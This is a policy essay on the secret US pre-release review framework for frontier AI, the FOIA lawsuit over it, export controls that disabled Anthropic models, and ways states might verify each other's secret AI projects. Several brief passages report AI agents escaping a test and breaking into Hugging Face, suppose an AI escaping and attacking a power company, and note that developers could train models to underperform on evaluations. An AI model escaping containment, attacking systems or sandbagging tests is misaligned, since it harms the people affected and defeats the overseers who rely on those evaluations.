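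Trump ordered that the benchmark be classified, but said nothing about classifying the framework. He added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can therefore refuse to take part. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if officials took 40 days instead of 30.

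The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) pointed out that the order didn't define a covered frontier model. It warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if big developers declined to join or if officials ran out of time to find the risks. It also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract hackers.

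### Export controls and a limited release

The agencies were still working on the framework when the government intervened in two releases. On June 12 the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered the company's own foreign staff, because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department had never before used its export authority to control access to an AI model.

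Officials did not disclose the security concern behind the ban. In an August letter to the administration, Gillibrand and four other senators (2026) said officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The government has not published the partners' names or explained how it chose them.

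OpenAI also announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, but gave access only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was limiting the release "at the request of the US government". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI went ahead with it the next day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that steps like these amount to licensing, regardless of the order's wording.

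No law required OpenAI to wait, and its 13-day delay was less than half of what the order allows. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Officials may still have been right about the danger. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

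Days after Trump signed the order, the press reported that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, to stop publishing its findings. CAISI had published findings on several models, including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials in a June 26 letter to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argued that its work had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that the NSA and CAISI could work together (Budd, 2026).

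Some of this secrecy predates the order. CAISI's parent agency had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their models, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### A finished framework that few people have seen

On August 3 the White House announced that it had met its deadline. Officials wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). One official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but told reporters this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

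The next day, officials briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* reported (Forlini, 2026). Companies that weren't invited learned nothing. Even those that attended were mostly relying on memory, Axios reported in September. Two companies could therefore remember the same rule differently and have no text to check.

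People briefed on the meetings gave Axios an outline of the framework. It applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Protect Democracy takes "employees" to mean the company's employees. If so, the review would also interrupt some of the company's internal use, an effect the order doesn't mention.

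Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so the review would mostly miss undisclosed models. They also left out open models but told companies this might change (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Daily Signal).

The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before release, according to Axios. This was a current concern because in July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. All of these details come from unnamed people, many of whom presumably had no copy of the framework to check.

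### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of its participants and the legal authority for it. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

By the end of August, only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the request, and it said it needed more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records by September 30. It argued that the information would soon be out of date, since companies released new models every few weeks or months and each review applied rules that nobody could examine in time. It cited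 earlier cases in which judges had sped up requests for similar reasons, including one about the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy also narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list.

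| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which is close to the standard for top secret information, "exceptionally grave damage". This claim is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. That official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the document later. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but a 2009 executive order requires a senior official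 to oversee the decision for each document. Officials had also described the framework at a meeting with companies, and it is unclear whether everyone there had a clearance.

Exemption 3 applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it. The Act could apply to parts of the messages about partners, but it is an odd reason to withhold a framework that officials wrote themselves.

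Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information from outside the government. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. This is probably its best argument. A company has a legitimate interest in hiding its customers from competitors, and spies would know where to look for a powerful hacking model if the government published a list of the organisations with early access to it. But neither is a reason to hide how officials choose the partners.

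Exemption 5 covers communications with the president, legal advice and internal deliberations. It clearly fits the draft order, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the finished framework less well, because the protection for deliberations covers advice given before a decision, not the decision itself. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and told Mitchell that final decisions like this are "textbook public records". The government could reply that it is still revising the framework. It could also rely on the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents.

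The draft order is also the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. So the four agencies may have no separate legal opinion, though the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue, might. The government listed no record of the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE.

Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government claimed that it couldn't separate even one passage in 60 pages. That is hard to believe, because the press had reported the framework's outline by August. A judge could settle the point by reading seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and there appears to have been none by early December.

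### Why keep it secret?

The White House didn't reply when reporters for Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* asked for its reasons. Mitchell reported two defences: national security and the fact that the framework was still evolving.

The security argument has some force if the framework describes how officials store and guard unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service would like to know which building a model is in, who can open it and what the logs record. But officials could remove those details and publish the rest. A coalition of 28 groups, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked for roughly this in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories conceded in their letter to Trump that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. Neil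 Chilson of the Abundance Institute drew a similar distinction, telling Mitchell that there might be reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The fact that the framework is unfinished is a weaker reason not to publish it. Agencies often publish draft rules and invite comments, and people who haven't seen a draft can't help improve it. Officials were also arranging early access to covered models all summer, without waiting for a final version.

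Secrecy may also make the review less effective. The scheme is voluntary, and firms that officials didn't brief may stay out because they don't know enough about it, according to Semafor. The coalition added that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench them. Independent researchers also can't tell whether the government tests for the failures they are studying. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published long analyses. METR and Redwood had gone through about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents involved. Protect Democracy points out that none of the three could know whether the federal review would catch the same behaviour, or whether the fixes they recommended conflicted with the review.

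Gillibrand and colleagues argue that if a secret process can shut off American models without warning, customers will hedge by adopting Chinese ones. The senators note that a Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the June ban. That is weak evidence, since a share price can rise for many reasons, but the argument is sound. A hospital that built its software on Fable 5 lost access to the model for more than two weeks, and still has no published rule to help it judge how likely this is to happen again.

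### De Mooy's five questions

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that officials should review powerful models before release and that parts of their testing should be classified. De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What De Mooy wants in public | What outsiders know |
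|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of ability that trigger review, and the standard of evidence | Reportedly, closed models with undefined "state-of-the-art" abilities and risks |
| How long can a review last? | A fixed limit, then release unless officials cite a legal power to prevent it | Up to 30 days, with nothing on extensions |
| Who gets early access? | The criteria for choosing partners | About 100 organisations by August, chosen by unknown criteria |
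| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority | No published procedure |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | No commitment to publish anything |

Her model is export control, where the United States has long published thresholds while keeping its assessment methods secret. The rules for encryption products, for example, have used a key length of 56 bits as a threshold. A company could count the bits in its own design and know whether it needed to worry about the controls, without learning how quickly the NSA could break a longer key.

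AI has no equally simple measure. Several laws and proposals set a threshold for the computing used in training, often 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, but the threshold goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year. If methods improve sixfold in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an equivalent model next year would need only about 3.3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Further training can also add abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use computing only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do. She also wants officials to review whole systems of interacting AI agents, because a group of agents may be dangerous even when each model alone is not.

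Publishing a threshold encourages companies to aim just below it. After the United States set performance limits on chip exports in 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within them. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do badly on whichever ability the rules specified. But the government could use a public screen alongside its secret tests. If officials reviewed every model above a fairly low public threshold, developers would know when to expect them, and the classified benchmark could still reveal a hidden ability.

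De Mooy's default to release is more debatable. It would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely and would force them to name a legal power to keep blocking it. However, officials who found a serious danger on day 29 might have no suitable power. The June ban relied on export law, which is poorly suited to a danger that may come from American users as well as foreign ones. The default would work better if Congress also created a temporary power to stop a release.

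### Capabilities, criteria and discretion

The benchmark is a secret about capabilities, and the usual reasons for hiding test questions apply to it. Few of the critics object to classifying it.

The framework mainly concerns criteria, such as which models officials review and who gets early access. A developer needs these to comply, and a legislator needs them to check whether officials treat companies alike. A rival would gain much less from them. It might want the exact score at which a model is covered, but officials could withhold that number and still publish the kinds of ability they test.

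The larger problem may be that few criteria exist. If the accounts given to Axios are accurate, the framework leaves its most important terms undefined, and keeping it secret would mostly hide how little it constrains officials. The June ban also suggests that officials have wide discretion, because they imposed it seven weeks before the framework was complete. The 28 messages about trusted partners, which span 84 days, suggest the same. They describe partners as "cleared" for access to a covered model, so officials appear to have been approving a company's early customers, however voluntary the review is.

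Discretion can be useful. In the spring of 2026, nobody knew what the next model would be able to do, and detailed rules written then might have been useless by the summer. But officials can also use discretion to retaliate. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The Commerce Department imposed the export controls separately, so the ruling doesn't show that they were retaliation too, but it does show why *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, rejects blind trust. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name one political party a trusted partner before an election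 and not the other. Without published criteria or a list of partners, the excluded party might never find out.

On the available evidence, the secrecy around the framework protects officials' criteria and discretion more than it protects the country's capabilities. That assessment could change if the text contains details of attacks or of how officials guard the models.

### What the task force and Congress could change

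Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That period ends around February 12, 2027.

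At the same meeting, according to Stan, members decided to ask the president's science advisers for a study of AI's dangers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules. The study doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

They are also setting up a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Its leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The system would help officials learn about incidents sooner, but nothing announced so far would require them to tell the public. Two days before the charter, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether companies could share models with foreign governments under it.

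Several bills would go further, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). This move would also reduce a conflict of interest, because the NSA's director now decides which hacking models the government reviews while the NSA reportedly uses such models itself. But a civilian agency could still keep its rules secret, and the Commerce Department, which imposed the June ban, is a civilian agency.

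A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. It uses the 10^26 threshold, so developers could tell in advance whether the law applied to them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. The Center for American Progress describes the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to address some of the same problems. The Center wants any presidential power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

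Congress could also pass a law requiring the administration to publish each new version of the rules, which the lawsuit can't do. If a judge orders the government to release the seven pages, the public will see the rules as they stood on July 31, but officials could replace them the next day without telling anyone. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

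## Whether states can reassure each other about AI they keep secret

Unlike Congress, a foreign government can't pass a law to make the White House publish its AI rules. A government that fears another country's secret AI has to rely on its own spies, on what the other country chooses to tell it, or on an agreement that lets each side verify that the other is complying. The country with the secret may want verification too. If Chinese officials can't tell whether the United States has a hidden project that is close to producing a decisive weapon, they have a reason to hurry their own work, even if no such project exists.

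### Why inspection agreements are rare

Rival states could often save money by agreeing not to match each other's weapons, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because inspectors would learn too much. A state could end the fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why these agreements are rare, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. But someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep to the deal.

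In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. An attempt to arm costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Let G be the cheater's gain from success, compared with the punishment for getting caught. Let S be what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if the watcher detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious. Leaving out the discount for delay, a large enough reward can deter cheating if

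[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 20, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. If G is 60, the watcher needs at least a 17% chance of detecting a failed attempt. For a much more powerful weapon, with a G of 150, it needs at least a 67% chance. Suppose also that inspectors with more than a 50% chance of detection would learn enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile. The two states could then agree to limit the first weapon but not the second.

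Iraq shows how inspections meant to reassure other states can also threaten the government being inspected. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded him. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons.

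The great powers limited battleships between the world wars, because spies could watch a ship for the years it took to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would notice how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that well-designed inspections can help. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. They settled for access to one missile plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

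These cases show that officials worried about what inspectors would learn. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome each time, because a government that plans to cheat will also complain that inspectors are spies.

### A weapons programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to verify limits on AI, because Soviet officials hid it inside research with real civilian uses. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons but did not require inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

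The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did make some, but its main purpose was to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. It eventually employed around 30,000 people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, found the Soviet account plausible for years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been on a day when the wind blew from the laboratory,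 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind.

Defectors revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Under pressure from London and Washington, Soviet leaders let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some areas and answered evasively, though an employee at one site let slip that it was working with smallpox. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, joined the tour believing that the United States had a secret programme too. He came home convinced that it didn't, and left for America the next year.

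Alibek's visit therefore reassured at least one senior official, but the arrangement didn't last. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's civilian biological sites, with military ones to follow. American drug companies disliked having Russian inspectors in their plants, Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without catching cheats, the two problems Coe and Vaynman describe.

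Two lessons carry over to AI. First, obstruction is poor evidence that a state is hiding something, because the Soviet Union had weapons to hide when it obstructed inspectors in 1991, while Iraq had none when it did so after 1996. Second, uncovering secret programmes depended heavily on defectors. Iraq also hid most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, and Coe and Vaynman report that inspectors learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family dispute.

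### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets states protect secrets during inspections. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Under "managed access", the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that the item has nothing to do with chemical weapons. At a factory that makes a secret coating for stealth aircraft, for example, inspectors could use an instrument that shows whether a sample contains a nerve agent without listing the coating's ingredients.

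Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The right is also weaker than it sounds, because the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

### What a secret AI project leaves behind

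Large AI projects need a lot of specialised chips, which need electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate the size below which outsiders are likely to miss a data centre. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that companies use to train AI.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
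|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site that a state tried to hide would be harder to find than this test suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could entirely rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts.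 The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate about that much, so a state could perhaps power such a site off the grid, and its electricity use might not reveal it.

Even at the lower end of that range, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's law, in about 290 days if each did 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. As training methods improve, the same site could produce a more capable model in the same time.

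Sales records are another trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips should be easier to follow, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the memory they need. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

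Staff may reveal a secret AI project. The public list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and the list for Google's first Gemini model has 1,254. But Biopreparat had about a hundred times as many people as the GPT-4 list and operated for some 16 years before Pasechnik defected. American AI researchers can leave the country or call a reporter far more easily than Soviet biologists could, but that may not be true of Chinese researchers on a military project. Scher suggests offering informants asylum for their families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects.

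Research into new AI methods is very hard to detect because much of it needs little computing power. According to an earlier analysis that Scher cites, developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls a cluster that small "effectively undetectable". But researchers have to test many ideas at a larger scale before they can trust them, and those tests are easier to notice.

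How a developer uses its AI is nearly as hard to see. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A company could therefore train an undisclosed model at a known site, and satellite images would look the same. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a dilemma that applies to any technology with both military and civilian uses. States may want to limit the military uses, but they don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones.

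### Six layers of verification

A state needs another state's cooperation to learn what happens inside a known data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors have to confirm four things: that a developer's description of its work is accurate, that the work follows the agreed rules, that known data centres aren't doing anything else, and that there are no hidden ones. They propose six "layers", each of which could in principle do all four.

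| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Skilled attackers could probably defeat today's chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The most thorough taps require redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors rerun random parts of it | Measurement errors leave room to hide |
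| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff can rehearse a story |
| National intelligence | Each side spies on the other | Third countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors make it possible to compare a site's chip use with the work it declares. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If the power meters show that all the chips were busy, but the declared work needed only 240,000 chip-days, undeclared work used the other 60,000, the equivalent of 2,000 chips running all month. But if the estimate could be wrong by 10% of the total, the site could hide 1,000 chips' worth of work within the margin of error.

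Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues think that determined states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them. Chip features could take the longest. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost immediately, but they will become less useful if AI takes over engineers' work and fewer people know what a project is doing.

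Baker and colleagues also propose an equivalent of managed access, in which the two sides would build a small, closed computing centre. The inspecting state would supply and run the chips, so it could trust the results. The host would control the building and everything that left it, so it could bring in a secret model for testing and ensure that little more than "pass" or "fail" came out. The missile sensor similarly provided the answer to one question and no other information. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic, using security features in existing chips, though a friendly company is much easier to work with than a rival state.

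The proposals cover work that uses thousands of chips for months. A small agency team adapting a finished model would probably use too little computing power to be covered, as would much early research.

States could still deter cheating by combining methods that are individually weak. Suppose four independent methods each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation. The chance that all four would miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance that at least one would catch it. That would be enough for the agreement on the more powerful weapon in the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, which required a 67% chance of detection, provided that the four methods together didn't reveal too much.

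The calculation is too optimistic if the methods fail together. A single decision, such as using only a few trusted staff, might defeat whistleblowers, interviewers and spies at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cheating state is secretive enough to defeat all four methods, and that otherwise each has a 60% chance of success. Each method still works 30% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one works falls to 49%. A cheater will also look for the weakest part of the system. If inspectors had a 76% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 30% chance of noticing secret work in a known one, a cheater would do better to use the known one.

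Every added monitoring method may also help the inspecting state spy, and better technology doesn't remove that problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor but harder to reach, because a state can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

### What European law leaves out

Existing AI laws mostly exclude military systems, so they do little to reassure foreign governments about those systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. A system for analysing drone footage would fall outside the Act if a company sold it only to an army, but the Act would apply if the company also sold it to a city's police force. EU lawmakers had limited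 room to go further because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

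The EU's AI Office can demand documents about a commercial general-purpose model and test it, either itself or through independent experts. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that these powers rest on published law, while the US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models to review. The AI Office could learn a good deal about a model that Anthropic sells in Europe, but probably nothing about a version that the NSA had adapted for its own use.

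### Allies without access

Allies had little say in June 2026 when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two best models. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). European leaders met President Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit in France soon afterwards, but they didn't discuss the controls, and RUSI found nothing conclusive in the summit's results.

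European governments and companies were already looking for alternatives. The European Commission had just announced a package that included support for European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can keep up with the leaders. The cost of training the most advanced models is multiplied by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. Even at the lower rate, a country that can just afford to train a $1 billion model today would need $8 billion to keep up in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, share resources with neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a reserve.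 They also want more spending on basic computer security, because most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failings that can be fixed without a frontier model.

A guarantee depends on Washington's willingness to honour it. If Britain held a copy of the weights in its own data centre, American officials couldn't switch the model off, but they would have another site to protect from theft. The United States might accept this arrangement for its closest allies and refuse it to everyone else.

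Open-weight models avoid the problem, and allies can test them together. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, although CAISI had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing. But on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. A country that depended on open models would therefore have had noticeably weaker tools for finding flaws in its own systems.

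Allies also know little about one another's secret AI. Pozniak and Sania warn that if several governments depend on the same few models, one fault could mislead them all at once. Classification makes it hard for anyone to find out how many governments share these models.

### An international agency, and talks between Washington and Beijing

The most ambitious proposals copy the institutions that govern nuclear technology. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to set standards for national regulators and check compliance. A separate agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Governments would have a strong reason to join, because few could make such chips themselves. Many steps in the AI supply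 chain have only one to three companies, while controlled nuclear goods have six to 59 manufacturers.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield's plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips, and he accepts that the case for it would weaken if better methods reduced that need.

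An AI agency with the same rules as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would learn little about military AI in the United States or China, the two countries whose secret projects worry others most. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian material to make them. The five recognised nuclear powers accept its inspections only at sites they choose to offer.

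The United States and China have begun to talk, but so far only about how to communicate. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. The White House called the meeting a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House told reporters that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

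The American and Chinese governments would have to reveal much less to use an incident channel than to allow inspections. If an American company's AI escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident, without opening a data centre or describing the model. But Beijing would have little way to check, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.
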